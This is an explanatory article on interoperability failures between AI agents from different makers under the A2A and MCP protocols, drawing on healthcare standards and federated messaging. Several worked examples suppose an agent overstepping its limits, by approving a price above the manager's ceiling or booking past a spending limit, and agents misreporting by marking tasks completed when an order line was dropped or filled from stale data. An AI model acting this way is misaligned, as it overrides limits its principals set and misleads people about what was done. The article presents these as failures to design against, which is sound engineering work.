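# Preventing interoperability failures between AI agents: lessons from healthcare and federated messaging

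## What two agents from different makers must agree on

AI agents are interoperable when agents from different organisations can hand work to one another and act correctly on what they receive. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as "an entity capable of autonomous perception, decision-making, and action". In most current agents, a large language model makes the decisions. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a goal as text, breaks it into subtasks, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

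Agents that one team designs together can rely on private conventions. Heterogeneous agents, which differ in model, software or owner and were not designed together, need a protocol. Sander and colleagues describe a protocol as a set of rules that fixes the format, sequence and meaning of messages. The format rules are usually written as a schema, which lists the fields a message may contain and the type of value each field holds. Instead of writing the code themselves, most developers install an SDK (software development kit), a library that implements the protocol in one programming language. The Go library, documented in pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), supplies types for messages and tasks and a fixed list of errors. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes the typical use, in which a coordinating agent in Python delegates work to a specialist agent in Java. Each SDK depends on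 how its team interprets a written standard, and two teams can interpret the same standard differently.

Protocols for software agents are older than language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, labelled each message with an act such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language, added a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content. Du and colleagues observe that both stayed largely in research prototypes because neither handled addressing across the internet, verifiable identity or governance. Industry produced the two protocols that matter most today.

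### MCP connects an agent to tools, A2A connects it to other agents

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes the problem as one of isolation, in which every new data source needed its own custom connection to the model. MCP replaces those connections with one standard. The specification distinguishes a host (the AI application), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers, which offer data, tools and prepared prompts. Each client connects to exactly one server. In the July 2026 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client lists the features it supports on every request, and the server lists its own when a client requests them.

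The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers cases where the other party is itself an agent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, version 1.0 of March 2026 was the first stable specification. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains the commercial motive, which is that common protocols spare businesses from building every connection by hand.

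A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client has no access to that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, the client sees only a published description, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. A single job often uses both A2A and MCP. For example, an office manager might ask the company's purchasing agent to buy ten office chairs for no more than 2,000 euros. The purchasing agent sends the order to a furniture supplier's sales agent over A2A, and the sales agent checks the stock database over MCP. The purchasing agent cannot tell whether that check took place.

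### One task from start to finish

In the terms of A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts in A2A*, the purchasing agent is the client and the sales agent is the remote agent. The client first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the supplier's web server. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card lists the agent's name and description, its skills, the kinds of content it accepts, its security requirements and the interfaces at which other agents can reach it. Each interface entry gives an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is one of three ways to carry A2A messages (JSON-RPC, gRPC or HTTP with JSON). The entries are in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. It then obtains credentials, such as an access token, outside A2A.

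A card is an agent's description of itself. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". A digital signature can prove who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent does what the card describes.

Next the client sends a message. For the chair order, in the HTTP binding of version 1.0 (earlier versions use other names and shapes), the body might look like this:

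```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "chairs-0417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Order ten office chairs, delivered by Friday." }
    ],
    "extensions": ["urn:example:price-ceiling:v1"],
    "metadata": {
      "urn:example:price-ceiling:v1": { "maximum": 2000, "currency": "EUR" }
    }
  }
}
```

Only the first three fields are mandatory. The sender creates the `messageId`. The `role` shows the message's direction, here from client to remote agent. The `parts` hold the content, and each part contains exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The price ceiling is in an extension invented for this example. Extensions are additions to the protocol that only some implementations support. The request headers list the protocol version and the names of the extensions the client requests.

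The remote agent may answer a trivial question with a message. For anything longer, it creates a task, which is A2A's record of a piece of delegated work, and returns it with a new identifier and a state. A task normally moves from submitted to working to completed. It can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected, and it can pause in one state for missing input or another for missing authorisation. The client can track the task by requesting it at intervals, keeping a connection open for a stream of updates, or giving the remote agent an address for notifications. When the work is done, the client collects the result, here an order confirmation, from the task's artifacts. The specification reserves artifacts for results and messages for conversation about the work.

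The specification gives conflicting requirements for when a remote agent must reply. Its description of the send operation requires an immediate reply, but its description of the request settings requires the agent, by default, to wait until the task has finished or paused. Two competent developers could therefore implement different behavior. A purchasing agent that assumes a reply means the task is finished might then report a purchase that has not happened yet, so a careful client checks the task's state.

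### Four levels of agreement

The manager can end up paying too much even if every component in this exchange works as its maker intended. Two agents have to agree on delivery (whether a message arrived, and how many times), format (which parts of the message the receiver can read), meaning (what those parts refer to) and authority (who may decide what). Sander and colleagues' definition of a protocol covers format, meaning and, to some extent, delivery, but does not mention authority.

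The two agents must agree on how to handle lost and repeated messages. The sales agent accepts the order at 1,900 euros, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives, so the purchasing agent sends the same message again. The A2A Protocol specification allows a remote agent to use the `messageId` to recognise duplicates but doesn't require it. A sales agent without that check opens a second task, and the company owes 3,800 euros for twenty chairs, although each order was within the ceiling. Status messages can also be lost. A client that loses its stream and reconnects may miss some, and the specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information. Du and colleagues list message loss and inconsistent state among the gaps left by fragmented agent frameworks, but they infer this from a comparison of designs and give no count of failures.

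The two agents fail to agree on format when the sales agent does not recognise the price-ceiling extension. The specification advises such an agent to ignore the extension and continue, unless its own card marks the extension as required. It gives similar advice about unrecognised fields, so that older and newer versions can keep working together. The sales agent therefore processes the request for ten chairs without the price ceiling. The supplier's cheapest chair in stock costs 260 euros, so the sales agent books ten for 2,600 euros, and the task ends as completed. This is a silent drop, in which the receiver loses or ignores all or part of a message while the sender sees no error. The purchasing agent could have caught the problem by first checking the sales agent's card for the extension, which the specification recommends for optional capabilities but does not enforce.

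Two agents that both support the extension can still interpret it differently. The value 2,000 arrives intact, and both schemas accept it. The office manager meant it as the maximum for the whole bill, but the sales agent applies it to the price of the goods before tax, and with value-added tax at 20 per cent the invoice comes to 2,400 euros. A schema can confirm that the maximum is a number and that the currency code exists, but not what the number covers, so the extension's written definition must specify that. Natural language does not remove the difficulty. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents coordinating in ordinary language must still connect the words to actions in the same way, which different interfaces to their tools can hinder.

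An authority failure can occur even when both agents understand the price ceiling. Suppose the chairs turn out to cost 2,300 euros. The sales agent pauses the task in the state for missing authorisation and asks for approval of the higher price. The specification lets a client pass such a request to a human or settle it directly, and the purchasing agent, which holds a valid token for the company's account, approves it. On the supplier's side, the specification leaves authorisation to each implementer, who decides based on the caller's identity and local policy. The supplier allows this customer to order on account up to 10,000 euros, so the sale goes through without the approval of the office manager, the only person with the right to raise the ceiling.

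Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. An engineer who sees a completed task in the log can tell that a message arrived and that the receiver could read enough of it to act. The engineer can tell very little from the log about whether both agents understood 2,000 the same way, or whether the agent that approved the price had the authority to do so.

### When miscoordination is a safety matter

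Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for cases where agents, "despite a mutual and clear objective, cannot align their behaviours" to achieve it. They separate it from conflict, in which agents with different objectives fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should compete. The strict definition assumes identical objectives, but they extend it to settings with a large element of common interest. A buyer and a seller fit this wider definition because, although they disagree about the price, both principals want a valid order on terms that both accepted. All four chair failures defeat that shared aim. If the supplier had told its agent to ignore ceilings, the failure would be a conflict, and better message formats would not fix it.

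In their own experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the driving rules of the United States, where drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions that have drivers move left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both agents had the same goal and each followed its own convention correctly, which shows that competence on each side is not enough. The models are now several generations old, and the researchers chose the clashing conventions on purpose, so the result does not estimate how often deployed agents fail.

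Hammond and colleagues also expect such problems to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. That is plausible for failures of meaning, since a stronger model may ask whether a ceiling includes tax. Better models help much less with a silent drop, because a model can't recover the ceiling by reasoning if the receiving software discards it before the model sees the message. Hammond and colleagues allow that safety-critical domains may need explicit protocols between agents, because agents do not always know when they need to coordinate, or on what.

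Most miscoordination is only a nuisance, such as chairs that arrive in grey instead of black and have to be sent back. It becomes safety-relevant when it causes harm, hides harm, or removes a limit that someone set. An agent hides harm if it reorders medicines for a ward and reports "completed" after the pharmacy's system has dropped one line of the order, because staff then have no reason to check. Removing a limit counts even when nothing bad follows. If the supplier's chairs had cost 150 euros each, the manager would have paid 1,500 euros and noticed nothing, but the purchase would have gone ahead with no ceiling in force, and so would the next one.

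### Older systems with the same problem

A2A reached its first stable version only in March 2026, so older systems that connect independent organisations have a longer record of failures. Two of these are healthcare standards from Health Level Seven International. HL7 v2, which dates from the late 1980s, carries admissions, orders and laboratory results between hospital systems as lines of text with vertical bars between the fields. FHIR, the newer standard, presents medical records as separate units, such as a patient or a prescription, that programs read and write over the web.

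The others are federated networks, in which servers run by many different operators exchange messages. Email is the oldest and largest. XMPP is an instant-messaging standard with a small core and many optional extensions. Matrix keeps a copy of each chat room's history on every participating server. ActivityPub is the standard that social-network servers, such as those running Mastodon, use to send each other posts, follows and deletions.

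Healthcare systems and federated messaging networks, like AI agents, have independent operators and no central control, which makes agreement hard. A hospital cannot install an update on a laboratory's computers, and a company buying chairs cannot repair its supplier's agent. Old and new versions therefore run side by side, and neither operator sees both ends of an exchange. The comparison is imperfect because hospitals usually configure and test each connection with a known partner in advance, whereas an A2A client may read an unfamiliar agent's card and send that agent work a moment later.

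The larger difference between conventional software and agents is how they handle missing information. Conventional software normally returns an error or stops when a mandatory field is empty, whereas a language model can fill in a plausible value and continue. The value is often right, and this tolerance is much of what makes agents useful. The sales agent, for example, can work out a date from "delivered by Friday" without a date field. But the chair order above also lacks a delivery address. A2A lets an agent pause a task to request missing input, and in the specification's example, an agent asked only to book a flight pauses to ask for the origin and destination. However, nothing in the protocol forces a model to pause. It may instead take the address from the company's last order, ship ten chairs to an office that has since closed, and mark the task completed. It may also act differently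 the next time, because, as Sander and colleagues note, small changes in a prompt can produce entirely different outputs.

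## Agree on the message format and on what happens to anything not understood

The chair order lost its price ceiling even though neither agent broke the A2A specification. A standard for many organisations must allow for needs its designers cannot foresee, so much of its content is optional. One system can send a field that the other never implemented, or omit a field that the other relies on, and both still comply.

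### Hospital systems that complied and still failed

HL7 v2 gave hospitals a great deal of this freedom. A v2 message consists of segments, one per line, each made up of numbered fields. In version 2.5, the segment that identifies the patient has 39 fields, and only the identifier and the name are mandatory. A hospital can also invent its own segments for information the standard lacks, giving them names that by convention begin with Z. It might define one to record that a patient's address must stay secret. Receivers normally skip segments they don't expect, so a laboratory that doesn't know about this one would print the address on its letters as usual. Hospitals coped by negotiating each new connection with the partner concerned.

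A later HL7 standard for patient summaries, the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture (C-CDA), narrows the choices with templates for sections such as allergies and medications. From 2014, a United States federal programme that paid hospitals and physicians to use certified record systems required C-CDA for exchanging documents. *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues, 2014) examined whether another system could import such documents reliably without prior negotiation. The researchers contacted 107 organisations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 software products, 17 of which held federal certification by the end of the study. Two of them inspected one document from each product by hand, checking seven kinds of data. They counted a repeated problem once per kind of data in each document.

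They recorded 615 observations, including both errors and variation the standard permits. The largest group, 161, concerned optional elements that some products included and others left out. Another 142 concerned wrong or missing medical codes, 110 concerned how the document was organised, and 97 concerned incorrect data. Even telephone numbers came in 12 patterns of dashes, brackets and full stops, which a person can read easily but a program can handle only with a rule for each.

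Missing optional data did more damage than untidy data. If a document lists a medicine but not when to take it, the receiving system can't remind the patient to take it every eight hours. The receiver also can't tell why a field is empty. The doctor may not have known the value or may have typed it as free text, or the sending software may never fill that field for any patient.

Passing the official validator did not show that a document followed good practice. Ten of the 21 documents produced no errors in the validator, but a second tool, which checked the content against good practice, gave the 21 an average score of 63 per cent, and the two sets of results showed no correlation. Several vendors told D'Amore and colleagues that they had concentrated on passing the validator, and almost all complained that there were too few worked examples. The samples came from volunteers and described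 fictional patients, so the counts don't measure how often real documents fail, though the researchers expected real exchange to go worse.

That was twelve years ago, and the later evidence measures other things. The Sequoia Project, an American organisation that supports the exchange of health records, began testing document content in February 2018. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* still lists optionality and ambiguous specifications among industry-wide problems. In a national survey, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, fewer than a third of the physicians often received information from outside organisations automatically in their own record system, and many of those who did found it hard to locate or use. The survey cannot separate the effect of formats from that of missing connections, but it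 suggests that two decades of standards and subsidies have not solved the problem.

### MCP libraries leave out mandatory rules too

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) reports a comparable count for MCP. It identifies 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification, each a rule about what a client or server may send and when. Only 59 (21.5 per cent) are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are required only in certain circumstances, such as when a server runs over the web, and the other 138 are recommendations or permissions.

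The researchers then checked all 275 clauses in each of the ten official SDKs. Their program reduces a library's source code to a list of its functions and the conditions under which the code calls them, so the same check works for Python and Rust. For each clause, a language model searches this list, reads the related code, and judges whether the library implements the clause. If the model is not confident, it searches again with new terms and then, if still unsure, searches the whole codebase. The 2,750 checks cost about $540.

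The program reported 1,270 apparent omissions, from 80 in the Go library to more than 200 in the PHP library. Human experts reviewed a sample of 400 verdicts. They found that 28 of 200 reported omissions were false alarms (14 per cent) and that 27 of 200 clauses the program had passed were missing (13.5 per cent). These errors roughly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than any single entry. In the Python library, 7 of the 20 reported omissions that the experts reviewed were wrong.

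The ten libraries Yang and colleagues studied omitted mandatory items (275 of 590, or 47 per cent) about as often as optional or conditional ones (995 of 2,160, or 46 per cent). These counts do not support their conclusion that optionality drives the omissions because developers implement the mandatory core and skip the rest. Optional clauses account for most omissions only because the specification contains more of them. One mandatory rule forbids a client to send a server any access token that the server's own authorisation service did not issue. The Python library checked only that a token existed and had not expired, and its maintainers gave the fault their highest priority. Yang and colleagues propose turning a few important recommendations into requirements. That seems sensible, but on these figures it would achieve little unless somebody also checks the libraries with a conformance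 suite. The figures predate MCP's July 2026 edition, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

An optional rule can matter for safety. An MCP server may change the tools it offers while a client is connected. If the server has announced that it supports change notifications, the specification recommends that it send one whenever the list changes. The TypeScript library did this automatically. The Python library had a function for sending the notification but did not call it when a developer added a tool. A client could therefore work from an outdated list, or pick up a new tool description without any sign of the change. The model reads these descriptions when it decides what to do, so an unannounced change can alter the agent's behaviour before the user can review the change.

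The security conclusions are less certain than the count, because a second automated step classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable and so filtered out almost nothing. The researchers submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20. A notification is also weak protection against a hostile server, because the operator can choose not to send it. It is safer for the client to keep a copy of the tool descriptions its user approved and compare them with what the server now offers.

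### Three rules for unknown content

No list of requirements will cover everything one agent may want to tell another, so the receiver also needs a rule for what it does not recognise. It can ignore the unknown part, reject the whole message, or obey a must-understand flag. The sender puts this flag on a part of the message to tell the receiver to reject the whole message if it does not understand that part.

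Suppose the purchasing agent sends three suppliers its order for ten chairs, with the 2,000-euro ceiling in an optional field. None of them has implemented that field, and all charge 260 euros a chair. A week later, the agent sends each of them an order for printer paper, and the only part they don't recognize is a label for the company's own bookkeeping. The agent flags the ceiling as must-understand and leaves the label unflagged.

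| Receiver's rule | Chairs with a price ceiling | Paper with a bookkeeping label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unknown content | Books the chairs for 2,600 euros and reports the task as completed | Delivers the paper |
| Reject any message with unknown content | Returns an error and sells nothing | Returns an error and sells nothing |
| Obey the must-understand flag | Returns an error that names the ceiling | Delivers the paper |

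Ignoring unfamiliar fields works well for the label because the buyer can add a field like this without waiting for every supplier to update. As the chair order shows, the same rule is harmful when the field is a condition of the sale. Strict rejection protects the ceiling, at least at first, but after a few paper orders fail, the purchasing agent's developers will be under pressure to strip everything unfamiliar from messages to this supplier. If they strip the ceiling as well, the next order for chairs will go through without a limit.

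The flag gives the better result in both cases because it leaves the decision to the sender, which can tell that the ceiling is a condition and the label is not. It also has drawbacks. If the chairs had cost 150 euros each, the refusal would have blocked a purchase the manager wanted. An overcautious sender may flag every field, which has the same effect as strict rejection. The receiver also has to support the flag, since older software that skips unknown fields will skip an unknown flag too. Protocol designers therefore need to include the flag from the start, or introduce it with a version that old receivers refuse.

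An AI agent may exceed a limit that its software has recognised. A supplier's software may recognise the ceiling and put it in the model's prompt, and the model may still book the chairs at 2,600 euros. The supplier should claim to understand a ceiling only if ordinary code compares the total with it before the order goes through.

FHIR builds this distinction into its format. Any element of a FHIR record can carry extensions, each with a web-style address that identifies its meaning. Anything that changes the meaning of the surrounding data must go into a separate element called `modifierExtension`. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting FHIR records for research databases, repeats the central rule that software must not process data containing a modifier extension it does not recognise. One of its examples is the "anti-prescription", an instruction that a patient must not receive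 a certain medicine. A program that skipped the modifier would read it as an ordinary prescription.

The same guide allows four responses. The software can apply the modifier if it understands it, reject the record, show a person the record's readable text without extracting data from it, or pass the case to a human reviewer. The last two are useful models for agents, because a supplier could show an order with an unfamiliar condition to a sales clerk when neither booking nor refusing it seems right. The separate element also makes the rule easy to automate. The validator GoFHIR gives a warning for an unknown ordinary extension and an error for an unknown modifier.

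The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, leaves the choice to the protocol's designers. Under its documented rules, a receiver should answer an unknown custom request with an error and ignore an unknown notification. Agent Client Protocol's *enum variant extension*, a proposal to extend the protocol, supports strictness where a value controls whether the receiver can fulfil a request correctly, but calls it needlessly disruptive for display information. That distinction would sort the ceiling and the label the same way the sender's flag does. But designers can sort only the content they foresee, and they are unlikely to foresee a company's spending rules or a hospital's secret addresses.

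### What A2A lets each side insist on

An A2A agent lists its extensions in its Agent Card, each with an identifying address and, optionally, a description, parameters and a `required` setting. All extensions are inactive by default. The client requests the ones it wants in the `A2A-Extensions` header, and according to A2A's guide to extensions, the agent's response should list the ones it has activated. The address normally includes a version number. An agent that lacks the requested version must not substitute another, and an extension must get a new address when a change breaks compatibility.

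Extensions may not add fields to the protocol's core structures or values to its fixed lists, so their data goes into the general-purpose `metadata` field. This keeps every message readable for agents that don't support the extension. It also made the price ceiling easy to miss, because the order looked complete without it.

The `required` setting is a must-understand flag that works in one direction only. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the sales agent must return an error if its card marks an extension as required and the purchasing agent does not declare support for it. The purchasing agent cannot mark its own ceiling as something the supplier must understand, whereas whoever writes a FHIR record could do this with a modifier extension.

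A cautious client can partly make up for this by reading the card before it sends anything and checking whether the response lists the extension as active. But the response may come too late, because if the agent replies only when the task has finished, the order may already have been placed without the ceiling. Listing active extensions is also only recommended, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the extension was ignored. It is safer to ask for a quotation first, check the price and the active extensions, and only then place the order.

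An extension can also be lost between two agents that both support it. In version 1.0 of A2A, the request header is `A2A-Extensions`. It is `X-A2A-Extensions` in ADK's *a2a extension*, part of the documentation for Google's agent-building toolkit, and in the specification of A2UI, an extension for sending user interfaces between agents. A receiver that looked for only one of these names would miss a request sent under the other and answer as though the client had never asked. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a commercial gateway that can allow, strip or reject each extension as messages pass through. If an administrator sets the gateway to strip the ceiling, the sales agent never receives it.

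For some extensions, designers reasonably choose to let agents silently ignore what they don't understand. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the data company Eon in which one agent questions specialist agents and assembles the reply. A specialist might report that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, but the reader could not check the number. Eon therefore wrote an extension that attaches the answer's provenance, including the database query, the sources and their freshness, the definitions used, and any caveats. The specialist declares the extension in its card, the client requests it in a header, and the provenance is sent in the metadata beside the text.

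Eon's receiver checks the types of the fields it knows, allows unknown ones, and never raises an error. If the provenance data is malformed, or too new for the receiver to read, the receiver drops it silently and the user still gets the text answer. Schifter's reason is that schema disagreement between two independently deployed agents "happens all the time". Rejecting every such message would deny users many good answers just because the receiver couldn't read the supplementary data.

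However, the coordinating agent uses the supplement's freshness data to qualify its reply. If the receiver drops that data, the user loses the warning that a source is three days old and gets a more confident answer than the facts justify. Eon could keep the tolerant rule and add a visible note that source information is unavailable. Developers elsewhere face a more basic obstacle, which Schifter also raises. A card can list an extension's address, but there is no registry where someone unfamiliar with the extension could look up what the address means.

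### The case for tolerant receivers, and the reply

The argument over strictness is much older than agents. In the 1980 Internet Protocol specification, Jon Postel advised developers to make their software careful about what it sends but "liberal in its receiving behavior". Engineers call this the robustness principle, or Postel's law, and many credit it with much of the internet's success.

The main argument for tolerant receivers is that every specification has gaps, which different developers will fill differently. Tolerance keeps the network running while people find and correct those gaps, and a flawed protocol in use is far more useful than a perfect one that nobody has deployed. Strict rules can also disrupt systems that made no mistake. Under the original rules of BGP, the protocol by which networks tell each other where to send traffic, a router had to reset its whole session with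 a neighbour after one malformed update, even though the neighbour might only have passed on a third party's error. Routers often forward such information without checking it. Many implementers ignored the rule and discarded only the affected route, and a later standard set out precise rules based on that practice. D'Amore and colleagues also invoked Postel's law for healthcare, and urged vendors to write importing software that reconciles differences in units and wording. They conceded that even the best software can't reliably supply data that the sender left out.

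The fullest reply is Thomson and Schinazi's *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413. They agree that software should survive defects and attacks, but they object to receivers that quietly accept input the specification doesn't provide for. A sender's bug then goes unnoticed because everything appears to work. Other developers adapt to it, and eventually every newcomer has to do the same. In their example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some servers broke off the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the fault, although the standard allowed extensions in any order.

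Thomson and Schinazi observe that protocols tend to settle at one of two stable points. If most receivers are strict, newcomers discover their mistakes at once and fix them, but if most are tolerant, newcomers have to tolerate the same mistakes as everyone else. Early implementations largely determine which happens, so developers of libraries for a protocol as young as A2A have unusual influence. As a remedy, Thomson and Schinazi propose actively maintaining the specification and sending explicit errors to people who can fix the cause.

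Their advice has limits, some of which they state themselves. It assumes that operators can update their software, but hospital equipment often can't be updated. A server that answers every faulty message from unknown senders can be used to flood others with traffic, so it may have to discard some messages silently. The Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted how widely the guidance applies.

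In RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi distinguish well-designed extension mechanisms from the robustness principle, because an extension mechanism's rules settle in advance what a receiver will do with new content. A2A's advice to ignore unrecognised fields is predictable in this sense, so the RFC is not an argument against it. The advice is weak because a receiver following it would ignore an unrecognised spending limit just as it would a bookkeeping label. A receiver that rejected every message with an unrecognised field would also fail to distinguish the two, and would reject messages over a label.

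The reply applies more strongly to language models than to the conventional software it was written about. Some readings of Postel's law have the receiver process a faulty message according to what the sender probably meant. Conventional programs could do this only in narrow cases, whereas a language model does it all the time. Suppose a German buyer's agent writes its price ceiling of two thousand euros as "2.000", with a full stop to separate the thousands. The supplier's model reads it correctly for months, which hides the fault, so nobody corrects the format. Then the supplier changes models, and the new one reads the ceiling as two euros and rejects every order.

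Agents can be lenient in interpreting text that people wrote for other people, such as a description of a chair they want. Amounts, dates, identifiers and limits should be in structured fields that ordinary code checks strictly before the model sees them.

### How to write a narrow shared profile

A profile is an additional agreement that removes choices from a broad standard. A2A supports this with "profile extensions", which can, for example, require every message to follow one particular schema. A group of companies that order office supplies from one another might agree on a profile as follows.

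1. List the actions that the receiver will take, then the information it needs for each. To ship chairs, the sales agent needs the item, the quantity, an address and a date. To take a binding order, it also needs the spending limit. Leave out any field for which nobody can name a use.

2. Make almost every remaining field mandatory. Where a value may legitimately be absent, require the sender to state this openly. A buyer without a ceiling should send "none", because an empty field could equally mean that its software doesn't support ceilings. This is the ambiguity that made empty fields in the clinical documents so hard to use.

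3. Allow one way of writing each value, and put the whole order into a single structured part of the message:

```json
{
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.example.order+json",
  "data": {
    "item": "office chair, model 12",
    "quantity": 10,
    "deliverTo": "Example Ltd, 4 Mill Street, Dublin",
    "deliverBy": "2026-12-11",
    "limit": { "type": "maximum", "amount": "2000.00", "currency": "EUR" }
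  }
}
```

The media type in the first line is an invented label for this kind of content. A2A defines an error for content types that an agent does not support, so a supplier that has not adopted the profile should refuse the whole order rather than process it without the ceiling. The sender must leave out the sentence "Order ten office chairs", because a tolerant agent could act on that alone.

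4. Decide what happens to additions. A simple rule is to reserve one field for conditions and another for notes. The receiver refuses an order if it finds a condition it does not recognise. It ignores unknown notes but lists them in its reply, so that the sender can see what had no effect.

5. Specify the errors as carefully as the orders. Each should name the field at fault and the rule it broke. Send a copy to a person at the company that made the mistake, because an agent that receives only "invalid request" may reword the order until something gets through, and the underlying fault will remain.

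6. Give the profile an address with a version number and have each supplier mark it as required in its Agent Card. A2A warns that this setting creates a hard dependency for every client, and it applies to the agent as a whole, not to one skill. A supplier that also wants to answer casual questions from strangers can run a separate agent for them. Check every gateway on the route as well. Affinidi's product, for instance, can reject requests that lack a listed extension before any other check runs.

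7. Publish complete examples, including orders that a receiver must refuse and the exact error for each. Include an order with an unknown condition, one with an unknown note, and one that costs a cent more than its limit. The vendors in the 2014 study lacked such examples, and each made its own guess.

8. Name someone who will answer questions about the profile and amend it. When two developers read a rule differently, that person should correct the text before either of them writes a workaround. If a group cannot find anyone willing to do this, it should keep the profile small enough that two engineers can settle a disagreement in one telephone call.

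## Change protocol versions without breaking agents that have not upgraded

A maintained profile will change, and so will the protocol beneath it. Companies won't all upgrade on the same day, so for months some agents will send messages that others can't read. A2A went through this in 2026, when version 1.0 replaced version 0.3 and changed the form of nearly every message.

### What changed between A2A 0.3 and 1.0

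*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, the project's list of changes, runs to several dozen items. These affect almost every client and server:

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How a receiver tells what type an object is | A `kind` field, such as `"kind": "text"` | The name of the field that holds the content, such as `text` |
| State of a finished task | `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
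| JSON-RPC method for sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Address on the Agent Card | A single `url` | A list, `supportedInterfaces`, with a version for each address |

The maintainers had sound reasons for these changes. In the A2A Protocol specification, one machine-readable definition now governs all three bindings, and dropping `kind` removed a label that duplicated information in the field names.

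The Python library also became stricter. Under 0.3, it let a server send a status update before creating the task. According to the A2A Project's *A2A Python SDK Migration Guide*, the same code now fails with an error.

Suppose the furniture supplier's agent reports that it has finished the chair order. In version 0.3, the event looks like this:

```json
{
  "kind": "status-update",
  "taskId": "task-52",
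  "contextId": "office-7",
  "status": { "state": "completed" },
  "final": true
}
```

Version 1.0 puts the same information inside a field named after the event. It drops `final`, because the server now closes the stream instead:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-52",
    "contextId": "office-7",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" }
  }
}
```

The buyer's software may expect either form, which gives four combinations.

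| Event sent | Parser expects | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Reads the event | Reads the event |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Reads the event | Reads the event |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Raises an error because mandatory fields are missing | Finds no `kind` it knows and skips the event |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Raises an error because it recognises no field | Ignores every field and is left with an empty event |

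The silent drops in the last column are inferred from the specification's advice on unrecognised fields and from the published sample code. The Python guide's example for 1.0 tests for four kinds of event and has no branch for anything else, so an empty event would pass through without an error. The purchasing agent would keep waiting for chairs that the supplier has already booked, and might eventually order them elsewhere. A final branch that raises an error would prevent this.

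A developer who follows the documentation can still write a parser that skips valid events, because *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* calls the new field `taskStatusUpdate`, but the specification and Google Cloud's reference pages call it `statusUpdate`.

Requests are less likely to disappear than events, because a server that knows only `SendMessage` will normally answer `message/send` with an error. Notifications have less protection. If a buyer gives the supplier an address for updates in March and the supplier upgrades in April, before the chairs ship, the update arrives in a form the buyer's software has never handled. The specification's example notification has no version header to reveal the change.

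### Compatibility modes work if someone switches them on

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a test published on Google's developer forum, ran versions 0.3 and 1.0 of the Python library against each other. It paired each version's client with three servers, which ran 0.3, 1.0, and 1.0 with a compatibility mode. Five of the six pairs worked. The 1.0 client could talk to the 0.3 server without a special setting because the new library translates for old servers.

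The 0.3 client failed with the plain 1.0 server. It downloaded the Agent Card, looked for `url`, and stopped with an error because the address had moved into the list. The specification defines a clearer error for an unsupported version, but the client stopped before receiving it. A failure at this point is fairly safe because the client has not yet ordered anything.

Compatibility mode is off by default. To enable it, the server's operator must add a 0.3 entry to the card and set a flag that makes the server accept old requests. If the operator changes only the card, old clients will send requests that the server can't read. One card can serve both versions because it contains the old fields beside the new ones, as ishymko's plan for 0.3 compatibility proposed.

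The test agent returned only a greeting in a single message, so the results don't cover status events. The contributor zeroasterisk reported in *ITK* that the project's integration kit was not checking the structure of streamed events either.

### How many pairs fail during a migration

Most teams can't upgrade to a new protocol version until the library for their language supports it. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the specification was frozen on 12 March 2026. The Python library reached 1.0 on 20 April, 39 days later. The A2A Project's *A2A Java SDK Documentation* (2026) gives 10 June as the date of the Java library's first general release, after 90 days. The JavaScript library followed on 22 July, after 132 days, so a company with a JavaScript agent had no stable 1.0 library for more than four months. Ghumare advises builders to plan around that gap.

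Suppose a share *p* of agents has upgraded, and agents on each version cannot read messages from the other. Two agents chosen at random fail to understand each other if exactly one of them has upgraded. Either agent could be the upgraded one, so the probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share upgraded | Pairs that fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 18% |

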